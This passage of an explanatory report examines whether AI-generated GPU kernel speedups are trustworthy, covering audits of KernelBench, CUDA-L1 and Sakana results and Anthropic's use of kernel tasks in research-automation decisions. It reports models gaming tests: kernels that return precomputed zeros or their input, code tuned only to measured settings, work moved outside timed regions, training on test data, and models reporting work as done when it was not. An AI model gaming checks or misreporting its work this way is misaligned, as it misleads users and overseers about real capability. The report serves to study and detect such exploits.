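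The revised median over all 250 tasks is 1.42×, less than half the mean, so a few very large speedups are still raising the mean. The largest, at 120×, comes from a task that runs a convolution and several further steps, then lowers every positive number to 0 and raises every negative number to 0, so the result is always zero. CUDA-L1's code checks for the setting that causes this and returns zeros prepared in advance. DeepReinforce calls this a "mathematical short-circuit" and counts it among the model's insights. The trick is clever in a way, but the speedup has no practical use because nobody needs to run a computation that always returns zero.

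*CudaForge* (2025), a paper on a rival system, found that nine of the ten solutions with the largest speedups DeepReinforce reported contain no custom CUDA kernel and instead rearrange PyTorch operations. These nine include the top two, the 120× solution and a one-line rewrite of the diagonal matrix task that scored 64×. The mean speedup over the other 248 tasks is about 2.4×.

The baseline also drew complaints. On the Hugging Face page for *CUDA-L1*, an outside tester reported speedups below 1.5× on five randomly chosen problems after correcting the timing and removing features that PyTorch already offers. One such feature was CUDA graphs, which launch a series of kernels with a single command and which CUDA-L1's code used but the baseline didn't.

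The test covered only five problems, and the tester didn't publish a table of results there. But DeepReinforce accepted the point, fixed the timing in its public code and added a comparison in which the baseline also uses CUDA graphs. Against that baseline, the mean speedup is still 2.81×, but the median is only 1.20×, and 147 of 229 kernels are more than 1% faster. About half of the remaining gain on the typical task disappears when both sides can use CUDA graphs.

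In November 2026, Li, Song and colleagues reported the harshest audit of the released kernels. They passed only 2 of 241 CUDA-L1 kernels, failed 148 and left 91 undecided. As with Sakana, most failures were for breaking the audit's strict rule on library calls, and 25 kernels gave wrong output. In the wider study, human reviewers allowed library calls that the code declared openly, and they cleared some of the kernels that the audit had failed.

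The auditors' new timings are easier to interpret, because they don't depend on what counts as a kernel. Li, Song and colleagues measured a typical speedup of 1.13×, compared with 1.41× in DeepReinforce's figures. They used a different chip, the A800, and an older version of PyTorch, which may explain part of the gap. They found no timing cheats among the released kernels. This is only mildly reassuring about the repair, because their test for hidden streams missed an example they had planted to check it.

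### Fixes and new exploits

Someone who takes kernel speedups seriously can reply that people found and corrected these errors. DeepReinforce counted the 82 false kernels itself and published the number. Sakana admitted its mistake within days and later built a stricter public benchmark. In both cases, the corrected speedups were smaller but still above 1×. Once someone fixes a timer, the same trick stops working for every later model, so old exploits are weak evidence against new results.

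Developers have also made cheating less rewarding during training. DeepReinforce capped the reward for any single kernel, so a kernel with a 100× speedup received little more than an ordinary good one. It also kept a database of more than 500 known hacks and used a second model, DeepSeek-R1, to examine suspicious code. The company reports that this model was right a little over 60% of the time, so it is useful mainly alongside other checks.

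The best evidence for the reply comes from live competitions. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* describes a defence that combines rules written by experts, a check for physically impossible speeds, and a language model that looks for cheating. In three contests for kernels on AMD chips, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) after the organisers introduced the defence.

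A ninefold reduction is impressive, though the count can include only hacks that somebody recognised. The remaining 0.37% may also matter more than its size suggests, because a leaderboard ranks entries by speed, and 152 undetected exploits would be far more than enough to fill its top places.

The KernelBench team is less optimistic about repairs than the reply suggests. They fixed many tasks and published guidance on spotting impossible results, but they write, "Even when we patch known exploits, new ones emerge, often even harder to detect." Later work supports this view. The detector that missed the two kernels in Agarwal and colleagues' tests was a defence against an earlier exploit, the use of library calls. Zhang and colleagues confirmed six more hacks among 453 winning kernels that had passed their stricter output check.

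Outsiders have often found the problem. Independent testers exposed Sakana's 150× kernel, and users on GitHub reported the lazy evaluation trick to DeepReinforce. Both developers had strong reasons to want a sound verifier, because an exploit spoils the training or the search as well as the published score, yet they missed flaws that other people found by reading the code. A new speedup that nobody outside the company has examined therefore deserves less trust than an old one that has survived outside scrutiny, even if the newer verifier is better.

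The Stanford lab recommends that people carefully inspect any high-scoring output, even after running every automatic check. No one could do this for 141,800 contest entries, but it is feasible for the one or two kernels behind a headline. CUDA-L1's 120× solution is short, and a reader who follows it to the end can see that it returns zeros. Outsiders were able to correct Sakana and DeepReinforce because both published their code, and they can't do the same for a company that publishes only the speedup.

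## The case that genuine speedups measure only a narrow skill

A kernel can be correct, honestly timed and much faster than its baseline, and still be weak evidence that AI can do research. People who hold this view accept that many speedups are genuine but object to the kind of task. In kernel work the goal is fixed and a computer can check each attempt, which is why even Clark calls it unusually easy to automate. A researcher has to choose the goal, may wait weeks for a result, and often can't tell at first whether the result means anything.

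The best-documented example is Anthropic, which once used a kernel task in its official safety decisions and then stopped. The main account is in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected partners because of its hacking skills. A system card is the report on abilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a new model.

### Anthropic's kernel task

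The model has to make a kernel run faster, and Anthropic records its best speedup on the hard version of the task. Anthropic estimates that a person would need 1 hour to reach a 4× speedup, 8 hours for 200× and 40 hours for 300×. The starting code must be very inefficient, because a person could not make well-tuned code 200 times faster in 8 hours. The table includes two later results, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026).

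| Model | Best speedup | Human effort for that speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252× | 8 to 40 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190× | Just under 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, experimental scaffold | 427× | Over 40 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399× | Over 40 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 372× | Over 40 hours |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 431× | Over 40 hours |

A scaffold is the program that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. Opus 4.6 scored lower than its predecessor with the standard scaffold and more than twice as high with a different one. METR's agents showed the same effect in 2025. With its experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 beat Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considers far more capable overall.

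Mythos Preview achieved a speedup on this task that would take a person more than 40 hours. That doesn't mean it can do any job that takes a person a week, because most week-long research jobs don't come with a quick test of every change.

These scores are probably genuine. Mythos Preview cheated on two other tasks in the same suite, by moving work outside the timed part of a program and by training a forecasting model on the test data. But Anthropic excluded the flagged trials, and people checked every top-scoring trial.

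Another task in the suite, speeding up the training of a small language model, supplied the trend that Clark cites. In June Anthropic found that its test machines had used different processors, which affected the speedups. It repeated the test on one type of processor, and the trend held, with speedups of 3.95× for Opus 4, 60.81× for Mythos Preview and 69.61× for Mythos 5. But Opus 4.8 reached only 32.64×, below the 50.67× of the older Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8's best attempts came close to the older model's best, but it typically stopped after one round of further optimisation, so these scores partly measure how long a model keeps optimising.

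### Why passing the test stopped counting

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, contains a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, to roughly two years' worth in one year, which is a progress multiplier of about 2 in this report's terms.

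Anthropic used the kernel task to test whether it could rule out that a model had reached this threshold. It reasoned that a model able to speed up AI research as a whole should also be able to do a small, well-defined part of it.

The test suite stopped being useful for judging danger once models passed it, because a model that passes may still be unable to pick a worthwhile experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported in November that the model had just about reached the suite's thresholds. Anthropic expected that models would soon solve every short, well-defined task that human experts can, but would still struggle with much longer projects and with working alongside people. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had passed nearly all the thresholds, and Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer provided evidence that a model was below the danger level. It kept publishing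 the scores only to compare models.

One task was still unbeaten, which was to write a compiler that passes at least 90% of a set of complex tests. Mythos Preview's compiler passed 77.2% and Mythos 5's passed 85.3%. Under a strict rule-out test, one failure would be enough to rule out that a model can automate research. Anthropic doesn't rely on this failure, which seems right, because it's hard to believe that a shortfall of about five points keeps a model from automating research.

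In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

### What Anthropic relied on instead

Anthropic based its April decision mainly on its staff's daily use of Mythos Preview since February, rather than on the tests. It judged that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones.

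In one published example about kernels, a user asked the model for a tutorial on carrying GPU optimisations over to another kind of chip. The model had read the kernel's source code but hadn't checked what Anthropic's production models use, so the tutorial's central argument was irrelevant. When the user asked for a "triple-check", four more mistakes turned up, including a function the model had invented. Later in the session, the model mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and reported that the run had finished. In a separate optimisation session, it kept rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky timing.

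Mistakes like these would matter less in a kernel test because the verifier would immediately catch an invented function or a wrong answer. In the tutorial session, a person had to notice them.

Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three more months of work on its scaffolding. Staff said its weaknesses included managing a vague, week-long task without supervision, understanding the organisation's priorities, and research taste. None of the 18 people in the Opus 4.5 survey had thought that model could do an entry-level job. Anthropic suspects that the Mythos Preview numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with respondents, as happened with Opus 4.5. That may be right, but such a discussion would not be a neutral check, because the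 employer expects a lower answer.

Some of the external evidence in the card is harder to reconcile with the narrow-skill view. External testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. It found four, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to think of, build and test those four. Finding such insights is much closer to research than tuning a kernel is. But the testers cautioned that the problem was especially suitable for AI because it was well defined and gave fast, clear feedback. They also saw the model judge its own ideas poorly, test hypotheses too little and draw overconfident conclusions. Those faults, together with a tight time limit, kept it from finding the fifth insight.

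Anthropic's follow-up of claimed research wins is more directly relevant to headlines about AI-written kernels. In the first weeks of internal use, there were several claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, it became unclear who deserved the credit once Anthropic had reconstructed the sequence of events.

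This check could mostly only reduce the claims, because Anthropic investigated successes that people had already announced. It would have missed contributions that nobody noticed, and Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias. But the first impressions were too generous even though they came from colleagues with full access to the records, who knew much more than a reader of a company's announcement does.

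### From 4× productivity to less than 2× progress

Anthropic separately asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, compared with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4×. Yet Anthropic estimated that the progress multiplier was below 2.

The main reason is that progress also depends on computing power. A researcher who writes code four times as fast can propose more ideas, but the promising ones still need large test runs, and the number of chips hasn't changed. Returns also diminish, since the easiest improvements go first. Economists summarise such a relationship with an elasticity, which measures how strongly an output responds to an input. If the elasticity is constant:

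progress multiplier = (productivity uplift)^e

where e is the elasticity. Anthropic did not publish its value of e, but it did estimate that a multiplier of 2 would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one staff reported, or about 40×. Solving 40^e = 2 gives e ≈ 0.19. An uplift of 4× then gives 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3, so the April estimate was probably nearer 1.3 than 2.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote independently of its research on Anthropic, arrives at a much lower requirement. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) divides progress into growth in training compute and improvements in algorithms. If each supplies half of the progress, doubling the total without extra compute means tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement, though Cotra allows for a range of 2× to 3×. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power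 for experiments. Cotra's simple model gives these equal weight, so the uplift to researchers has to be the square of the increase in the pace of algorithmic improvement, or 4× to 9×. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find raises the requirement to about 10×.

By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12× from internal models. The table applies the formula above to both requirements:

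| Uplift needed to double progress | Multiplier at 4× uplift | Multiplier at 12× uplift |
|---|---|---|
| About 40× (Anthropic, April) | 1.3× | 1.6× |
| About 10× (Cotra, November) | 1.5× | 2.1× |

The April multiplier is well below 2 under both requirements. For November, whether AI had doubled the pace depends on which requirement is used, and nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the estimate behind its figure.

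The uplift itself is also uncertain. METR (2026) regards surveys of this kind as useful but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. Output figures offer a partial check. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, an eightfold increase in code might mean only a little over twice the research output, and the effect on progress would be smaller still.

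### How far outsiders can check the judgement

Anthropic wrote the threshold, tested the model and decided that the model had not crossed it. Admitting that AI had doubled the company's pace of research would invite demands for new safeguards or regulation. A company that wants investors also has reasons to exaggerate how much its models can do, so its judgment could be biased in either direction. Outsiders can't measure that bias. Anthropic says its decision is informed but concedes that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

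In April, even a measured acceleration in model progress did not settle whether AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic tracks its models with an index that combines hundreds of benchmarks. With Mythos Preview included, recent progress on the index was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the earlier period ended. Taken alone, most of that range would meet the threshold. But Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI. It called this attribution its most direct evidence, and also the evidence it was least able to support in public.

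METR (2026) examined a similar argument in Anthropic's February risk report, which covered Opus 4.6, and found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing reply as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of its own tests.

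The complaint about partial automation is a problem for the narrow-skill view, because a model that can't replace a researcher might still double the pace of progress by being extraordinarily good at a few things. Anthropic considers this unlikely. It argues that so much talent and computing power already go into improving models that a specialised skill would have to be extreme and consistently useful to have that effect, and that staff would notice such a skill.

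### The later models

Anthropic still published the kernel score in June but said its decision did not rely on the score. Mythos 5 exceeded the old trend in overall capability by about as much as Mythos Preview had, which Anthropic read as a one-time jump rather than a growing acceleration. Anthropic's internal measures, most of them unpublished, showed AI speeding up the work meaningfully but well short of doubling the pace of progress. The gains were concentrated in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgement. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, Anthropic found 41 cases in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't.

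In July Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and that neither was close to replacing its researchers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gave much the same assessment in September and reported that internal research was speeding up in line with existing trends.

Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In early November, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

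Anthropic made its most recent decision when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, again judging that it had not crossed the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) rejects that decision, citing an outside estimate from a few days earlier that AI research at Anthropic was moving about 1.9 times as fast.

That estimate came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed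 about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview fairly well. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers now have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

METR's findings weaken the reassuring conclusion that Anthropic drew in April, but they don't show that kernel scores measure research progress. Opus 4.6 had already reached 427× in February with its experimental scaffold, and Mythos 5 reached 431× in June, an increase of about 1%. Staff-reported uplift rose from about 4× in April to about 12× in November. Neither survey figure is precise, but a test whose scores barely change can't track a change of that size.

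Someone who takes kernel speedups seriously could answer that models mastered kernels first and research sped up a few months later, as they would expect. That makes kernel skill a plausible early sign of faster research, though the evidence is one sequence of events at one company. The acceleration METR measured was also on well-defined tasks, and Lorica points out that it is unclear how far it extends to more complex real-world work, the same doubt people raise about kernels.

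## How far scores fall when the tests are corrected

The sceptics' best-known cases, Sakana and CUDA-L1, are two bad results from 2025, and they don't show how much to discount a speedup that a developer reports today. One way to estimate that is to rescore ordinary results on a corrected test. Zhang and colleagues, a team from Meta and Stanford, did this in July 2026. On their corrected version of KernelBench, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, so kernels that had looked 43% faster than PyTorch on average were 12% slower. Most of the fall came from a fairer baseline, and much less from catching exploits.

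### What Zhang and colleagues changed

They tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each model wrote five kernels for every task without feedback. The fastest correct kernel for each task counted towards the model's average, a geometric mean.

The corrected baseline is faster because it uses the Tensor Cores, the parts of an NVIDIA chip that specialise in multiplying matrices. PyTorch doesn't use these for ordinary 32-bit numbers unless the programmer turns on TF32, a mode that rounds the numbers slightly before multiplying them. This takes one line of code, and large matrix multiplications can then run up to eight times as fast. KernelBench's original baseline left TF32 off, so a model could score a large speedup by turning it on and letting NVIDIA's own library do the multiplication.

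Another check ran each kernel on hidden inputs from four distributions: the original numbers, and the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Larger and smaller numbers expose rounding errors, and reversed signs expose kernels that work only on positive numbers. A kernel that failed on any of the four no longer counted as correct.

GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which had scored 374× by returning its input, failed when the signs were reversed. The kernel contained correct code for inputs of any other size, so it would have passed a test that varied only the size. Zhang and colleagues kept the sizes fixed because engineers legitimately tune kernels to sizes they know in advance.

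Finally, they dropped three Level 2 tasks whose correct output is always zero, including the one behind CUDA-L1's 120× result. GPT-5.5 had used the shortcut in all three, with speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×. Restoring them would raise its Level 2 average from 0.85× to about 0.98×.

### Where the fall comes from

On Level 2, where many tasks include a matrix multiplication or a convolution, nearly all of the fall came from correcting the baseline. Turning on TF32 in the baseline cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85×. On Level 1, the hidden inputs cut the average from 1.37× to 1.17×, and TF32 then cut it to 0.90×. The ReLU kernel alone accounts for more than a third of the drop to 1.17×, because its score of 374× raised the geometric mean of the 100 tasks by about 6%.

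Zhang and colleagues also counted how many tasks each correction affected:

| Level | Baseline only | Hidden inputs only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (100 tasks) | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
| Level 2 (100 tasks) | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| Level 3 (50 tasks) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |
| All 250 tasks | 53 (21.2%) | 29 (11.6%) | 6 (2.4%) | 162 (64.8%) |

A task counts as affected by the hidden inputs if at least one of the seven models had a kernel that passed the old check and failed the new one, so the 11.6% is not a cheating rate. No single model can have failed this way on more than 14% of the tasks (11.6% plus 2.4%), and most models probably failed on fewer. Similarly, a task counts toward the baseline figure if the faster baseline cut at least one model's speedup by half or more.

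The 11.6% also mixes exploits with honest mistakes. One GPT-5.5 kernel, for example, was probably not an attempt to cheat. It calculated a variance by subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers, which is a well-known source of rounding errors. It was accurate on the original inputs, but some of its answers were off by 0.24 when the inputs were three times larger.

A stricter correctness check can raise the average speedup. When Zhang and colleagues re-scored the same GPT-5.5 kernels for Level 1 but allowed only a tenth as much rounding error, the average rose from 0.90× to 1.25×. The average includes only correct kernels, and most of the kernels that failed the stricter check were slow. The share of tasks with a correct kernel fell from 99% to 83%, so an average speedup means little without the pass rate. Neither number measures memory use, and 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more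 memory than PyTorch did.

### Why 0.88× may be too low

The best evidence that models can beat a fast baseline comes from the same paper. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in BF16, a 16-bit number format. PyTorch automatically uses the Tensor Cores for BF16, so a model can't gain speed just by switching them on.

| Model | All levels, 32-bit with TF32 | Level 2, 32-bit with TF32 | Level 2, BF16 |
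|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88× | 0.85× | 1.63× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80× | 0.73× | 1.24× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61× | 0.57× | 1.08× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60× | 0.62× | 0.98× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57× | 0.60× | 0.81× |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48× | 0.65× | 1.19× |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47× | 0.62× | 1.10× |

On Level 2, five of the seven models beat the BF16 baseline and none beat the TF32 baseline. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to memory traffic, because the chip multiplies BF16 numbers twice as fast as TF32 numbers, so moving data takes up a larger share of the total time and fusion saves more.

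That is probably part of the reason, but it doesn't fit their example. The task is a matrix multiplication followed by four light steps, and GPT-5.5's fused kernel scored 1.70× in BF16 but only 0.21× in 32-bit. By their estimate, the multiplication takes about 0.8 milliseconds with TF32 and the other steps take 0.15 milliseconds. A fused kernel that saved nothing would therefore score about 1×, but the 32-bit kernel took almost five times as long as PyTorch.

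A likelier explanation is that many of the kernels ran without TF32. Zhang and colleagues say they re-timed the baseline but left the models' kernels unchanged. A kernel that uses NVIDIA's library for the multiplication without turning on TF32 will lose to a baseline that has it on, however good the rest of the kernel's code is. They acknowledge that the correction penalises models that rely on the library for multiplication. A user could often fix such a kernel with the same line of code that sped up the baseline. So 0.88× is a fair score for the files GPT-5.5 produced, but it probably understates how well the model writes kernels.

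The 1.63× average includes only the tasks GPT-5.5 solved, which were 84.5% of Level 2 tasks in BF16, compared with 99% in 32-bit. Both baselines also ran PyTorch without torch.compile, its tool for automatic fusion. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a paper on training models to write kernels, reports generally lower scores for all models when the baseline uses torch.compile.

The models in this test also could not revise their work. METR's agents had already shown in 2025 how much repeated attempts and better prompts can improve results. An agent that timed its kernel would notice when PyTorch was faster and could keep the PyTorch code. The 0.88× figure measures only first drafts, so by itself it is poor evidence about what agents can do.

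Few of the kernels that survived both corrections were exploits. Zhang and colleagues used two language models to review the code of all 453 kernels that still beat the baseline, and both models flagged the same six. The researchers first classified all six as exploits, then cleared two that only fixed the length of a loop to suit the task, leaving four, or 0.9% of the 453.

The fastest of the four kernels scored 8.3×. It multiplied each row of a table by the wrong number, which hardly changed the final average because the inputs were random. When Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs from the prompt and asked the models for new kernels on these four tasks, the models no longer produced the exploits.

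The true number of exploits is probably higher than four, because a kernel counted as one only if both readers objected to it. One reader objected to eight more kernels, which used incorrect algebra but stayed within the tolerance. The other objected to 34 more, mostly over how they handled unusual values. Even if all 42 were bad, about 90% of the fast kernels would still be legitimate as far as the two readers could tell.

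### Tasks too small to time

A speedup can mislead even when the kernel is correct and the baseline is fair, because the task may be too short. In the first version of KernelBench, dozens of Level 1 and Level 2 tasks took only microseconds on an H100. Launching a kernel takes a few microseconds, so the launch could account for most of the measured time.

Suppose that launching a kernel takes 10 microseconds and its work takes 3. A kernel that does the work three times as fast cuts the total from 13 microseconds to 11, a speedup of only 1.18×. But a program that merges five such steps into one launch cuts the total from 65 microseconds to 25, a speedup of 2.6×, although the work in each step takes as long as before. That gain is real for programs made of tiny steps, such as a language model generating one token at a time, but it almost disappears when each step takes several milliseconds.

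In KernelBench v0.1, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab resized the tasks on both levels so that each should take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The running time of the ReLU task rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds, and that of square matrix multiplication from 0.347 to 3.81. Small tasks can raise or lower a score, so old scores can't be converted into new ones with a standard discount.

The lab also repaired many of the tasks that METR had filtered out. In some, one step cancelled another, as happens when a softmax is applied to a single number. In others, a network carried information from one run to the next. The lab added a tool that draws test inputs from several distributions, but left it off by default.

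These repairs did not stop the ReLU exploit. GPT-5.5's kernel checked for an input of 1.6 billion numbers, far too many for the old 0.013-millisecond task, so the model must have been working on an enlarged version. But larger tasks make this kind of exploit easier to spot. The lab recommends comparing each result with a speed-of-light bound, the shortest time in which the hardware could do the work. An H100 can move about 3.35 terabytes per second, so it needs at least 3.8 milliseconds to read and write 1.6 billion four-byte numbers. PyTorch takes 6.97 milliseconds, so a kernel that does all the work could be at most about 1.8× faster on that chip. Zhang and colleagues used the somewhat faster H200, but a speedup of 374× is impossible on either chip.

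### Other audits

KernelBench-Verified changes the numbers that a kernel receives, but not the size of the task, and it times each kernel by itself. Other researchers changed more than this:

- Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, timed kernels on settings that the models had not been able to measure.
- *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, tested whether faster kernels made training faster.
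- Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted bugs to test the output check itself.
- The developers of GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up whole codebases, had a language model look for exploits in the submitted code.

The table also includes the audit by Li and colleagues, which covered the kernels from Sakana and CUDA-L1.

| Audit | What it examined | What counts as a failure | Failures |
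|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego | 53 kernels that agents had sped up | Little or no gain, or wrong output, on a new setting | 30% |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | Agents' results on 43 kernel tasks | The kernel is faster alone, but training is not | 73.8% |
| Sarkar | 9 kernels with planted bugs | The bug passes a check at one fixed size | 100% |
| GSO's developers | Attempts to speed up real software | A language model judges the change to be an exploit | Up to 30% per model |
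| Li and colleagues | Kernels that existing verifiers had accepted | Wrong output or a forbidden library call | 56% to 71% |

The percentages differ so much mainly because each audit defines failure differently.

**New settings.** Gallego had three models improve kernels for an Apple chip over 10 to 15 rounds. After each round, the models saw their results on a few settings, such as particular grid sizes. The instructions required code that worked for any setting, and no prompt encouraged cheating. Yet in nine of the 16 failures, the model had tuned the kernel to the measured settings at the expense of others. On one task, Claude Opus 4.7 sped the code up 8.14× on the measured settings but made it 10% slower on a new one.

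Two of the other failing kernels gave wrong answers, and three relied on statistical features of the test data. The last two failures did not reflect flaws in the kernels, because the new setting was already running close to the limit of the hardware. With only 53 kernels, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 43%.

Whether the nine tuned kernels are failures depends on who uses them. Databricks deliberately has its agents tune kernels to known sizes, so a slow path that never runs does no harm there. But the slow path matters a lot to a forecaster who wants to know whether the model found a generally better method.

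The 30% may also be too low, because the instructions for three tasks revealed the new setting by mistake and some models wrote special code for it. Gallego reran these tasks with and without the hint. On one, GPT-5.5's speedup on the new setting was 2.31× with the hint and 0.68× without it.

The workshop study used a harder test. Agents spent 100 steps speeding up each kernel in isolation, and the researchers then put the kernel into a working model and measured how fast the model trained. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints the full study and counts a result as reward hacking whenever the kernel ran faster in isolation but the model did not train faster.

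This definition is too broad to give a rate of exploits. It catches kernels that switch off part of the calculation that training needs. But a legitimate kernel for an operation that takes 1% of the training time would change the total by less than the noise in many measurements, and would then fail about half the time. The 73.8% still shows how often isolated speedups failed to carry over.

At step 10 of the agents' search, the share of tasks with a faster kernel exceeded the share with faster training by 26.4 percentage points, and by step 100 the gap had grown to 57.8 points. Asking the agents to review their work after every improvement cut the failure rate from 78.5% to 59.1%, but asking at random intervals helped at only one of the three frequencies the researchers tried. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used a similar test on agents that rewrite their own program,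 and found that later versions exploited kernel tests less, although nobody had selected them for this.

Sarkar mixed the nine kernels containing planted bugs with 15 correct ones. A check at one fixed size passed all 24. A check that varied the sizes and compared the output with a more precise calculation caught all nine bugs and passed the 15 correct kernels. One softmax kernel worked at a size of 256 but failed at 3, because it mishandled the leftover space when a row didn't fill a block.

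Sarkar wrote the bugs, so the experiment can't show how often models make such mistakes. The fixed-size check must also have been looser than KernelBench's, because one bug doubles every output of GELU, a common activation function, and KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01 plus 1% would catch that on ordinary inputs.

Li and colleagues ran six existing verifiers on 716 kernels. Of the Sakana and CUDA-L1 kernels that a verifier had accepted, only 4% to 10% gave wrong output. Most failures were for library calls rather than wrong output. Human reviewers, who applied a looser rule, put the overall failure rate at 44% to 52%.

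*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) found that newer models also call libraries instead of writing the kernels themselves, though Claude Opus 4.7 rarely did. Kimi K2.6 produced correct code for 23 operations, but kernels in the required language did most of the computation in only 10 of them. Library calls matter when judging whether a model can do a kernel engineer's job, but they don't make a measured speedup false, and a company that only wants fast software need not care about them.

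**Whole codebases.** GSO's tasks come from real software packages, and a model succeeds if its change reaches 95% of the speedup that a human expert achieved. The developers had GPT-5 read each change several times, took a majority vote, and found that 18% of attempts were exploits that passed the correctness tests. In one of those attempts, GPT-5 replaced NumPy's exponential function with a table of 65,536 stored answers for one number format.

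Exploits that met the speed target made up 1% to 5% of all attempts, including those that missed the target. These figures don't show what share of the attempts that met the target were exploits. For some models that share must have been substantial, because OpenAI's o3 dropped from second place to sixth when the developers removed exploits from the ranking.

Larger programs may give agents more opportunities to pass tests with incorrect code. In SpecBench, agents write entire programs, such as databases and compilers. Nearly all the agents passed the tests they could see, but the worst shortfalls on hidden tests grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length.

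### Which correction matters most

If a kernel spends most of its time on a large matrix multiplication or convolution, the baseline matters most, and it should use the Tensor Cores at the same precision as the kernel. TF32 makes no difference for operations that treat each number separately, such as ReLU. Varied inputs matter more for these operations, because a model can find a shortcut that works for every number in the test. For tasks that take microseconds, the most useful correction is to make the task larger.

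The size of the reported speedup also helps identify the likely error. TF32 makes a multiplication at most about eight times faster, so leaving it out of the baseline can make a kernel with no real speedup look 8× faster, but not 100×. An exploit or a task with a trivial answer is much more likely to explain a speedup in the hundreds. Between 1× and 2×, an unfair baseline is the more likely problem, and correcting it can erase the whole gain.

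Testing kernels in new settings and full workloads matters more for agents than for single attempts. An agent that makes 100 attempts against the same timer has many more chances to fit its kernel to the test than a model that writes five kernels without feedback. The failure rates of 30% and 73.8% both come from repeated searches of this kind. Zhang and colleagues tested no agents, so their finding that only 0.9% of fast kernels were exploits can't be applied to agents' results.

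## Whether harder-to-cheat benchmarks can be trusted

GPT-5.5's apparent 43% gain on KernelBench became a loss when tested with a fairer baseline and hidden inputs. Newer benchmarks build in such corrections and defend against most known exploits, yet developers still report large speedups on them. In November 2026 a team at Amazon reported an average speedup of 4.40× on NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench. That result is more trustworthy than Sakana's was only if the new tests catch most of what the old ones missed.

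### The speed-of-light bound

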